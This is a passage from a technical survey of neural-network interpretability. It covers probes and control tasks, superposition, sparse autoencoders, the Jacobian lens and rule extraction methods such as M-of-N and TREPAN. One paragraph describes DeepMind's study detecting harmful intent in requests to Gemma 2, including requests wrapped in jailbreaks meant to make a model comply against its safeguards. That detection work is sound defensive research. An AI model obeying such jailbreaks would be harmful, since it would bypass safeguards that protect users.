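A probe's accuracy can also come from what the probe itself has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang measured this by comparing a real task with a control task. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so "cat", for example, had the same tag every time it appeared. A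 probe can do well on this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

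The three probes score almost the same on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have reached its score largely by memorising words. A probe of that size for another task, finding the word each word grammatically depends on, scored slightly higher on random labels (93.0 per cent) than on real ones (92.3 per cent). Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their ranking. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy for parts of speech than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may have come from making individual words easier to recognise.

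*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticised the design of these control tasks. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag, and the task does not look much like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questioned the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

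Researchers still use control tasks, and they now sometimes design the random labels to test for a shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe might have learned only to recognise position. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. But high selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the property, since the copying unit with no outgoing weight would also pass the test.

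### More features than units

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought of and labelled. To find what else a layer represents, researchers need a method that works without labels. The method must also handle superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

A layer with two units can represent three features by giving them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for feature A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. The reading for each feature is found by multiplying the layer's activations by the corresponding numbers in that feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing any negative result with zero. When only A is active, the layer's activations are (1, 0), and the three readings are 1, 0 and 0. When A and B are active together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87),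 and A and B each read about 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, their directions cancel to (0, 0), the same activations as when no feature is active. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once, which is plausible for language, where most concepts are absent from most sentences.

Neither unit in this layer corresponds to a single feature. The first, for example, goes up for A and down for both B and C. Principal component analysis cannot recover the three features either, because it returns at most two directions for two units. If the features occur equally often, one at a time, the variance is also the same in every direction, so no axis stands out.

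Connectionists would have called this a distributed representation, but the researchers who took up the problem in language models traced it to a different source. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) cites Olshausen and Field, who explained in the 1990s how the visual system could represent many signals with a few cells active at a time. It also lists independent component analysis, which Bell and Sejnowski published in 1995, among the earlier methods. Sejnowski had also worked on NETtalk and the sonar classifier, but the paper's review does not mention those studies.

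### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild the activations of a larger one. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) gives the usual form. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The vector z is much longer than x, and each of its entries is called a latent. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the original layer, so together the columns form a dictionary of candidate features. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty for activity in z, for example

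‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ),

where a larger λ produces fewer active latents.

The penalty is needed because a long dictionary can rebuild the same vector in many ways. In the example with three directions, latents of 1, 0 and 0 rebuild (1, 0), but so do latents of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel. The first set has a total activity of 1 and the second 2.5, so the penalty favours the first, which uses only one direction. A common alternative is to keep only the largest k latents.

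The latents have no labels, so researchers usually run the autoencoder over a large body of text, collect the passages that activate a given latent, and have a language model describe what those passages have in common. To score the description, they have another language model use it to predict where the latent will be active, then compare the predictions with the actual activity.

Anthropic did much to popularise the method. In 2023 its researchers applied it to a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They split the activity of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, many of them easy to describe. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* appeared the same year. In 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial language models, and found millions of features, including one for the Golden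 Gate Bridge. When the researchers held this feature at a high level, the model mentioned the bridge in answers about other things. These results made it seem possible to produce a readable list of everything a language model represents.

### Comparisons with probes and random networks

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check autoencoders against, so in 2025 researchers began testing whether autoencoders were useful for tasks that other methods could also do. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them by building classifiers for many different datasets. Classifiers based on an autoencoder's latents sometimes beat simple baselines on a single dataset, but they did worse on average. Adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, members of the team wrote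 that promising results for autoencoders had repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough method for comparison.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in parallel. They wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, a language model with nine billion parameters. Some of the harmful requests were wrapped in jailbreaks, texts meant to make a model comply with something it would normally refuse. For the main test they used requests from other datasets and jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected the autoencoder to do well on this test, since a classifier built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on incidental patterns in the training data.

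The opposite happened. They scored each classifier by its probability of rating a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new requests. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did noticeably worse on the new requests than on familiar ones. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also lost up to 0.048 on the new requests, so the reconstruction had left out some relevant information.

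Smith and colleagues suggested several explanations. The autoencoder might have missed the right features or learned accidental features just as well as relevant ones, or "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because they had used it to clean the data. One of its most predictive latents responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless requests contained questions. Without that discovery, the linear probe might have learned to detect punctuation. They decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority but did not consider it useless.

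Heap and colleagues tested whether the features reflected what a model had learned. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Anthropic's 2023 study had made this comparison for a one-layer transformer and found that the description scores clearly separated the trained model from the random one. The scores still separated trained from random to some extent in the small Pythia models, but overlapped in the largest. The scores fell to about chance only when each occurrence of a word received a new random code, so that nothing consistent about the word remained.

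In the random models, the latents tended to respond to one word or a few at every depth, while in the trained models they became less tied to particular words in later layers. For a latent that responds to one word, a description such as "active on the word 'table'" is accurate and scores well whether or not the network has learned anything about tables. Heap and colleagues suggested that the autoencoders might even accurately represent what a random network does, which is to pass on the structure of its input. This is a new version of the objection to Elman's tree, that the data and the architecture can produce neat categories without training. A high average score is therefore no longer much evidence for the features of trained models, though this doesn't show that those features are false.

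*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented in 2026, used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. The example with two units shows how this can happen. A dictionary containing the opposites of the three directions has none of the true features, but it can still rebuild (1, 0) perfectly by adding (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87).

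In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accepted that autoencoders may be a poor choice for acting on a concept the researcher can already name, which is what most of the negative studies had tested. But they argued that autoencoders are much better at finding concepts nobody had thought of. The question-mark latent supports this argument, since nobody at Google DeepMind had thought to look for it. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that researchers could also uncover such flaws in a dataset with simpler methods, for example by looking at the texts to which a linear probe responds most strongly. Autoencoders therefore need to be compared with simple methods for discovery too, as they were for classification, where they failed to do better.

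### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a dictionary whose entries already have names. Each entry is a direction associated with one token, meaning a word or part of a word, in the model's vocabulary. To find these directions, they calculated how a small change to the activations in a middle layer would change the activations in the final layer, at the same position in the text and at all later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts, which gave a matrix J for each layer. They then read a vector h from that layer as

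softmax(W_U · norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales the vector and W_U is the model's own final step for turning activations into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of the words that h tends to make the model more likely to produce, now or later. The averaging is there to separate a general tendency to mention something from the needs of one particular sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues called this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of derivatives. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. They defined the J-space as the set of vectors that can be made by combining a few of these directions. They compared it with the global workspace, an idea from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain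 can use it at once. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still produced fluent text but had trouble with complex reasoning. They took no position on whether the model has experiences.

They acknowledged that the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, that its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and that the number of directions allowed in a J-space vector is somewhat arbitrary. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on an open model, which tests the lens but not the larger claim about a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discussed that claim from a neuroscience perspective in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but they did so after several exchanges with one of the researchers, while the Anthropic report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Dehaene also co-authored the method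 that Giulianelli and colleagues had used to test their probes at every position.

Anthropic wrote in a companion post that the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, including producing correct grammar. If so, the lens probably would not show how a model keeps track of a plural subject until it reaches the verb, and a probe would still be the better tool for Elman's question.

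## Extracting rules from weights and units

Decompositional methods of rule extraction are meant to describe how a network computes its outputs from its inputs. They turn each unit into if-then rules, then combine the rules from layer to layer until they refer only to the network's inputs and outputs. A probe can show that a layer holds information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, but not how the network computed this from the words.

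### From a unit to a rule

The procedure treats each unit as on (1) if its total is above zero and off (0) otherwise. It then searches for sets of inputs that turn the unit on regardless of the other inputs. In the example unit, input a alone contributes 4, which is not enough to overcome the bias of −6. Inputs a and b together contribute 8, so the unit is on whether c is 0 or 1, and the method writes the rule "if a and b, then on". It finds similar rules for a and c, and for b and c. It discards the set of all three inputs because the shorter rules already cover that case. The three remaining rules are equivalent to the single rule "at least 2 of a, b, c".

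Negative weights lead to conditions with "not". Suppose the unit also has an input d with a weight of −4. Inputs a and b now turn it on only if d is off, since with d on the total is 8 − 4 − 6 = −2, but a, b and c together turn it on whether d is on or off. That makes four rules: three that combine two of a, b and c with "not d", and one with a, b and c. They too reduce to a single rule, "at least 3 of a, b, c, not d". The search never has to try "not a" or "d" as a condition, because turning off an input with a positive weight, or turning on one with a negative weight, can only lower the total.

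The method chains the rules by substituting them into the rules of the next layer. If an output unit is on only when the example unit and another input, e, are both on, adding e to each of the example unit's three rules gives three rules for the output, each with three conditions. If the output instead requires two hidden units with three rules each, there are nine combinations, and with four such units there are 81.

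Treating units as switches can also make the chain wrong, even when the rules for each unit are right. Suppose the example unit's output is h and the next unit's total is 10h − 9. With two inputs active, h is 0.881 and the total is −0.19, so the next unit is off. The total rises above zero only when all three inputs are active (h = 0.998). The extracted rules treat h as 1 in both cases, so they give "at least 2 of 3" where the network computes "all 3". Corbett-Clark (1998), in *Explanation from Neural Networks*, objected to decompositional methods on these grounds. He cited a proof that a network of sigmoid units can compute some yes-or-no functions that a network of switches with the same layout cannot.

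### Gallant's test and Fu's search

Stephen Gallant's connectionist expert system of 1988 avoided this problem because its units took only three values: +1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for unknown. In the medical version that Baron describes, units for symptoms fed units for diseases, which fed units for treatments. During a consultation many symptoms were still unknown, so the program needed to work out which conclusions it could already draw. For a unit with inputs u₁, u₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on, it tested whether

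|sum of w × u over the known inputs| > sum of |w| over the unknown inputs.

If so, no later answer could change the sign of the total, and the unit took the sign of the known part.

With inputs of −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, the example unit's majority vote has the total 2a + 2b + 2c and needs no bias. If the user has confirmed only a, the known input contributes 2 and the unknown inputs could subtract up to 4, so the program can't decide yet. If the user also confirms b, the known inputs contribute 4 and c can subtract at most 2, so the program can conclude "true" without asking about c. If the user denies b instead, a and b cancel out and the program has to ask about c.

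Gallant used almost the same comparison to justify a conclusion. The program took the inputs that supported the conclusion and added them to a rule, largest weight first, until their total weight exceeded that of the inputs left out. If a and b were confirmed, for example, it produced "if a is true and b is true, then conclude true". The knowledge base was a matrix of weights and contained no such rule. Because the program wrote one rule for each case, it never had to search all the combinations, and the rule was certain to be correct for that unit. But users saw only the rule for their own case and had no overview of what the network had learned.

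Fu wanted to extract the whole set of rules with his method, KT. It searched each unit for combinations of inputs that pushed its output above or below a threshold. It wrote each combination as a rule for a temporary symbol, then eliminated these symbols by substitution. Finally, it dropped conditions from the rules as long as accuracy on the training data did not change significantly. Fu set the input layer's weights to large values before training, to push the sigmoids towards 0 or 1. According to Corbett-Clark, on a dataset of iris flowers KT was more accurate than C4.5, a program that learns decision trees directly from data, and on two medical datasets it was equally accurate. KT needed five rules for the irises, but Fu did not report how many for the medical problems.

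### Why complete rule sets are expensive

A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ sets of inputs to consider, which is over a million for 20 inputs. Krishnan's COMBO, a later method similar to Fu's, sorted the weights to search the combinations in a more efficient order, but the computation required still grew exponentially. Other researchers limited the search. Saito and Nakano tested combinations of symptoms on a whole diagnostic network. They allowed at most four conditions per rule and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs.

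A better search cannot remove all of this computation, because some of it comes from the form of the rules. A majority vote among 21 inputs needs a separate if-then rule for each of the 352,716 sets of 11 inputs. No rule can be left out, because each covers a case that the others miss. If rules can include counts, the same vote takes only one, "at least 11 of 21".

Counting rules do not solve the problem for whole networks. Suppose a network has one hidden unit for each of three requirements, "a or b", "not a, or b", and "not b", and an output unit that is on only when all three hidden units are. The third requirement means that b must be off, so a must be on to meet the first and off to meet the second. The output is therefore never on, and the smallest exact set of rules for "on" is empty. A method that always found the smallest exact set could decide whether any list of such requirements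 has a solution. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

Mostefa Golea published a proof in 1996 that finding the smallest set of if-then rules equivalent to a trained feedforward network is NP-hard. The result applies only to exact equivalence, the smallest set and the worst case, so a fast method could still find short, approximate rules for most of the networks people train. Later researchers tried to develop such methods.

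### Rules that count

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, based their method on rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true". They noticed that ordinary searches often returned a long list of rules that could be combined into one rule of this form. If several inputs have nearly the same weight, only the number of active ones matters, so a method can work with a few groups of inputs instead of a great many subsets.

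The networks that they built from hand-written rules already had some meaning. Their program KBANN gave each intermediate conclusion its own unit, and included extra connections of low weight so that training could add conditions the rules had missed. After training, extraction had six steps:

1. Sort each unit's incoming weights into groups, repeatedly joining the closest until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other.
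2. Replace every weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove groups that can never decide whether the unit is on, and groups that make no such difference on any training example.
4. Retrain the biases with the weights fixed and a steeper sigmoid, since the earlier steps may have changed when each unit turns on.
5. Write each unit as a rule in which a weighted count of true conditions must exceed a threshold.
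6. Replace the weighted rule with plain M-of-N rules, unless this would take more than five.

Suppose a unit has a bias of −11, three weights that average 6.1 and four that average 1.1. Two of the large weights add up to 12.2, which is enough to turn the unit on. One large weight and all four small ones add up to only 10.5, so the small weights never affect whether the unit turns on. Step 3 removes them, and the rule is "at least 2 of 3". When more than one group matters, the last step can produce several rules. For example, if 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, must exceed 10, three rules result: two of the first group, or one of the first and two of the second, or all three of the second.

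Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a protein binds to start the expression of a gene. They had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long, and 14 rules from the biological literature, which classified none of the sequences as promoters. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between DNA that a cell keeps and DNA that it removes when it makes a protein. For this they used 21 textbook rules and 1,000 examples.

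On new promoter sequences, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks and significantly more accurate than rules from three programs that worked on rules or data directly. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules, the networks and two of those programs did not differ significantly in accuracy, and the third program could not handle the task. Towell and Shavlik also compared M-of-N with Subset, their version of the search for individual combinations. Subset produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions. The M-of-N method reduced a promoter network of about 3,000 connections to nine rules, though five of them kept numerical weights.

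The table shows how often the rules gave the same answer as the network on the training examples:

| Problem | Method | All examples | Examples the network got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | Subset | 87% | 24% |
| Promoters | M-of-N | 99% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | Subset | 86% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | M-of-N | 93% | 31% |

The rules matched the network's output in 99 per cent of cases, but they rarely reproduced its mistakes. An engineer who read them to learn where the network was likely to fail would miss most of its failures.

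Towell and Shavlik observed that their rules could be more accurate than the network. They explained that networks sometimes fit accidental patterns in the training data through many small weights, which extraction removes. When they changed the training to reduce this overfitting, the rules lost their advantage on promoters. Corbett-Clark complained that the extraction steps change the network by an unknown amount, so the explanation has no guaranteed relationship to the original. He accepted that this did not matter for Towell and Shavlik's main purpose of improving a set of rules.

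The results were more encouraging for scientific discovery. Some of the original promoter rules concerned the twist of the DNA helix, and the network learned to ignore them during training. Two of the other programs also dropped these rules or rarely used them, so the result was probably not peculiar to one method. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that nucleotides outside the two main binding regions mattered less than a published hypothesis suggested. They also thought that M-of-N rules might suit the biology, because a protein can bond to DNA at several places and promoter activity can occur if enough of these bonds form.

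The method still depended on the initial rules to name the hidden units, and it assumed that training would not change what each unit stood for. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually stable, but without initial rules the units could not be named this way.

### Training networks to be readable

Some researchers restricted the weights so that they would correspond to rules, rather than trying to interpret whatever training produced. McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky designed RuleNet for problems in which rules transform short strings of letters. For example, a rule for strings with A first and G third might turn AEG into GEB by moving the G to the front, keeping the E and adding a B.

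In RuleNet, each condition unit represents the "if" part of a rule and has a matrix of weights for the "then" part. The unit's activation determines how much its matrix contributes to the output. Ordinary training could leave the weights at values that match no rule, so RuleNet's training included a step called projection, which changed the weights to a form with a symbolic meaning. A condition could require only one letter at each position in the string. Each block of the "then" matrix had to be either all zeros, which ignores a letter, or the identity matrix, which copies it. Baron reports that RuleNet recovered exactly as many rules as the researchers had used to generate the strings, and performed better on new strings than an ordinary multilayer network.

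Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, developed projection into a way of interpreting units after training. Each counting rule has a template, the pattern of weights that an ideal unit for that rule would have. With inputs of 0 and 1, the template for "at least n of m conditions" has a weight of −p for each condition with "not", p for each of the other conditions, and 0 for every input outside the rule. Its bias is (0.5 + the number of "not" conditions − n) × p. For n = 2, p = 4 and no "not" conditions, the bias is (0.5 − 2) × 4 = −6, so the example unit matches the template exactly.

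When a unit's weights don't match any template exactly, the method finds the best p for each candidate template and chooses the template closest to the actual weights. For the unit with weights 3, 4 and 5 and a bias of −6, recoding the inputs as −1 and +1 halves the weights to 1.5, 2 and 2.5 and makes the bias zero. The closest template is again "at least 2 of 3", now with three weights of 2. The squared differences from the actual weights add up to 0.5, or 4 per cent of the sum of the squared weights. Alexander and Mozer used this percentage as a rough check on whether a rule fitted its unit.

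The recoding also makes the search much smaller. A unit with 20 inputs could match more than 46 billion counting rules, but Alexander and Mozer showed that with inputs of −1 and +1 they needed to compare only 110 templates. On an artificial problem where the task was to detect when exactly two of six conditions held, their method described one hidden unit as "at least 2", another as "at least 3", and the output as the first but not the second. These rules classified all 432 cases correctly. Ordinary if-then rules would have needed 15 lines of six conditions each.

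On real data, such simple rules were sometimes less accurate than the networks. For promoters, the method produced a single rule, which required at least 5 of 13 nucleotides to match. It was right on 87.6 per cent of new sequences, compared with 94.2 per cent for the network. For predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes and for diagnosing breast tumours, the rules' accuracy was within a percentage point of the networks'. Alexander and Mozer acknowledged that Towell and Shavlik's rules were more accurate, but doubted whether a formula with seven weighted terms was a symbolic rule, or one that people could reason about.

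Pruning was a less restrictive way of making networks readable. Setiono removed every weight the network did not need, then grouped the remaining hidden activations into a few levels instead of forcing them to 0 or 1. In Corbett-Clark's account, a splice-junction network went from 1,220 weights to 16 and took 16 rules to describe. A network for classifying sonar echoes went from 186 weights to 15 and took eight rules. In both cases, the rules were about as accurate as the network.

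In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI applied a similar idea to language models. They trained transformers in which almost every weight was zero, then pruned each one further to isolate the circuit for a simple task. One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the right type of quotation mark. In that circuit, one unit detected quotation marks and another distinguished single marks from double ones. A later step copied the type to where the model had to produce the closing mark. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

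The readable sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models offered a better compromise, but the researchers had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. RuleNet had avoided these drawbacks because its restrictions matched the rules that had generated its data, but nobody knows of a similarly short set of rules behind ordinary text.

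### Deeper networks

Most of these methods were designed for networks with one hidden layer. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, beginning with a method from 1988, and found that most of the methods suited only shallow networks. In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) still knew of only two decompositional methods that worked on feedforward networks of any depth, DeepRED and REM-D.

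Both methods work backwards from the output. They grow a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. Each path through the tree becomes a rule, such as "if unit 3 is above 0.6 and unit 8 is below 0.2, then class 1". For each condition in a rule, they grow another tree on the previous layer and replace the condition with that tree's rules. If a rule has three conditions and each has four replacements, it becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, each of which goes through the same process at the next layer down. The running time of both methods grows exponentially.

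Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own method, ECLAIRE, replaces a whole rule at once. For every training example, it records whether all three conditions held, then grows one tree to predict this directly from the network's inputs. If that tree has four paths to "yes", the original rule becomes four rules instead of 64. ECLAIRE does this separately for each hidden layer, combines the rules and decides each case by majority vote. With the tree-growing program the researchers used, the running time is proportional to dN³m, for d hidden layers of at most m units and N training examples.

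They compared it with REM-D, a faster version of DeepRED, and a single tree trained only on the network's inputs and answers. The table gives the average number of rules, with fidelity in brackets:

| Task | Hidden layers | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Tree on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial XOR task | 64, 32, 16 | 9,150 (88.1%) | 3,337 (88.2%) | 87 (91.4%) | 1 (53.0%) |
| Breast cancer subtype | 128, 16 | 4,141 (92.3%) | 1,573 (92.3%) | 48 (94.7%) | 22 (93.0%) |
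| MAGIC, particle physics | 64, 32, 16 | 5,143 (81.0%) | 3,617 (81.1%) | 396 (87.4%) | 58 (85.4%) |
| MiniBooNE, particle physics | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 263 (86.4%) | 1,183 (87.3%) | 1,485 (94.6%) | 151 (94.1%) |
| Recognising 26 letters | 128, 64 | 16,203 (4.1%) | 13,144 (4.0%) | 1,219 (55.7%) | 468 (60.3%) |

ECLAIRE clearly improved on the two earlier methods, which were no better than guessing on the letters. It is less clear how much using the hidden layers helped. They were essential in the artificial task, where each example had ten numbers and the answer depended on whether the first two fell on opposite sides of 0.5. A tree trained on the answers alone found no pattern, whereas ECLAIRE's rules mostly tested the right two numbers, though it produced 87 rules for a task that four can describe. On the medical and physics tasks, this kind of tree came within two percentage points of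 ECLAIRE's fidelity with fewer than half as many rules, and on the letters it did better.

ECLAIRE's rules also differ from Fu's in that they link inputs directly to answers. They do not mention the hidden units used to derive them, so they do not show the steps by which the network reached a decision. Even the largest network in the table had only 248 hidden units, yet ECLAIRE extracted 1,485 rules from it, with nearly six conditions each. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that using half of the training examples roughly halved the number of rules and reduced fidelity by at most half a percentage point, but this would still leave hundreds to read.

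### Rules from transformers

Researchers have since shifted from extracting rules after training towards building symbols into networks from the start. In their July 2026 review, *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano counted 273 studies that combined symbolic explanations with deep learning between January 2017 and June 2025. Of these, 79 extracted symbols from trained networks, and the number of such studies levelled off after 2020. They counted 123 studies of hybrid systems, which use both networks and symbols. They listed formal reasoning at the scale of large general-purpose models as an open problem.

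Friedman and colleagues (2025) tried to extract rules from part of one such model, GPT-2 small, an early language model with about 124 million parameters. They used features rather than single units, and wrote rules for how each feature depended on earlier words. Sparse autoencoders had found these features in the output of the attention layers, which carry information from one word to another. One kind of rule links words that need not be next to each other. For example, if a Canadian city appears and "speaks" comes later, "English" becomes more likely. They could describe most features well with about 100 such rules each.

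That is a lot of rules for one feature, and the model has thousands of features in every layer. Friedman and colleagues also needed rules that require a word to be absent. "English" should not become more likely if the city is Montreal, so the first rule holds only when that name is missing. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had rules of this kind. Descriptions based on the passages that activate a feature can easily miss such rules, because those passages don't include the ones where "Montreal" suppresses the feature.

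## Extracting rules and simple models by querying the network

Pedagogical methods of rule extraction feed inputs to the network, record its outputs, and fit rules or a decision tree to the results, without examining the weights or hidden units. Researchers call the network an oracle because they can use it to classify any input, including inputs that never occurred in the data. Since the network computes every output, these methods avoid the errors that come from treating sigmoid units as switches. The difficulty is choosing which inputs to try. When the network has many input variables, there are too many combinations of values to test them all, and the method provides no direct information about the untested ones.

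A poor choice of test inputs can produce a wrong rule, as happened in Saito and Nakano's search through combinations of symptoms. To test a rule, they turned on the inputs it required and left all others off. They then turned on the inputs it ruled out and checked that the answer changed. Craven gives a case where this test fails. Suppose a network gives "yes" when x₁ is on and x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all off, but the search allows only two "not" conditions. The rule "x₁, not x₂, not x₃" passes because x₄ is off throughout the test, but it is wrong whenever x₄ is on.

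Saito and Nakano also developed a range-growing method for numerical inputs, which Baron describes. It starts from a training example that the network correctly classifies as positive. For each input, it finds the range of values over which the network's answer stays positive while the other inputs stay fixed, and it combines these ranges into one rule. If the rule also covers known negative examples, the method grows ranges around those and subtracts them. It repeats this until the rules cover every positive example.

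If the example unit's inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, starting with a and b on and c off gives the rule "a above 0.5, b above 0.5, c anything", which is correct for binary inputs. Starting with all three on gives a rule that covers every possible input, because the method changes only one input at a time and turning the unit off takes changes to two. Subtraction does not help, because the ranges around the all-off case also cover every input.

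### TREPAN

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik adapted the usual procedure for learning a decision tree from data by using the network to supply more data. Their program, TREPAN, first replaces each training example's label with the network's prediction. It then grows a tree from the top, choosing at each node the test that best separates the classes.

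An ordinary tree-learning program such as C4.5 runs short of examples as the tree grows. With 400 training examples, a node four levels down receives about 25 on average, so its test may reflect chance. TREPAN makes up the shortage by generating random inputs that satisfy the tests on the path to the node. It then gets the class of each input from the network, a step called a membership query. In the experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 examples to choose each test.

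TREPAN keeps the generated inputs plausible by drawing each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data. But it draws the values independently, so it can, for example, generate a patient with two symptoms that never occur together.

TREPAN's tests can be M-of-N rules. To build one, it finds the best test on a single input, then repeatedly adds a condition, either keeping the number of conditions that must hold the same or raising it by one. For the example unit, it can go from "a" to "a and b" to "at least 2 of a, b, c", which completes the tree with one node. A tree that tested one input at a time would need five. TREPAN does not allow the same input to appear in two M-of-N tests of the "or" kind on one path, because generating an example that satisfied both could become a hard satisfiability problem.

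Most tree programs finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands the node with the most to gain, using the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated proportion of inputs that arrive at node n and fidelity(n) is how often the tree agrees with the network on them. A node that receives half of all inputs and agrees on 90 per cent of them scores 0.05. One that receives a tenth and agrees on 40 per cent scores 0.06, so TREPAN expands it first. If the user stops the program early, the tree already covers the most important distinctions.

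TREPAN keeps querying the network about inputs that reach a node, and makes the node a leaf once it has established, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error, that the network assigns at least 95 per cent of those inputs to one class. The user can also limit the size of the tree. Craven and Shavlik allowed up to 15 internal nodes (nodes that contain a test).

They extracted trees from networks with at most one hidden layer of up to 40 units. The four tasks were to diagnose heart disease (303 examples), recognise promoters (468), recognise stretches of DNA that code for proteins (20,000), and predict the party of members of Congress from their votes (435). All percentages are for new examples:

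| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 nodes | TREPAN nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data on every task, though the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer nodes, but M-of-N tests are longer than ordinary ones. When measured by the number of conditions in their tests, TREPAN's trees were slightly larger than C4.5's on two tasks, twice as large for promoters, and much smaller for protein coding (36 against 155). Craven and Shavlik argued from these counts that the trees were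 as comprehensible as conventional ones, but they did not test this on readers.

Fidelity is an average, so it can be high even when the tree and the network agree poorly on the cases the network gets wrong. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the number of mistakes they share can be calculated from the table. The promoter tree repeated only about 40 per cent of the network's mistakes, while the voting tree repeated more than 80 per cent. An engineer looking for the network's faults could therefore learn much more from the voting tree. Towell and Shavlik's rules had also missed most of their networks' mistakes, even though their method read the hidden units.

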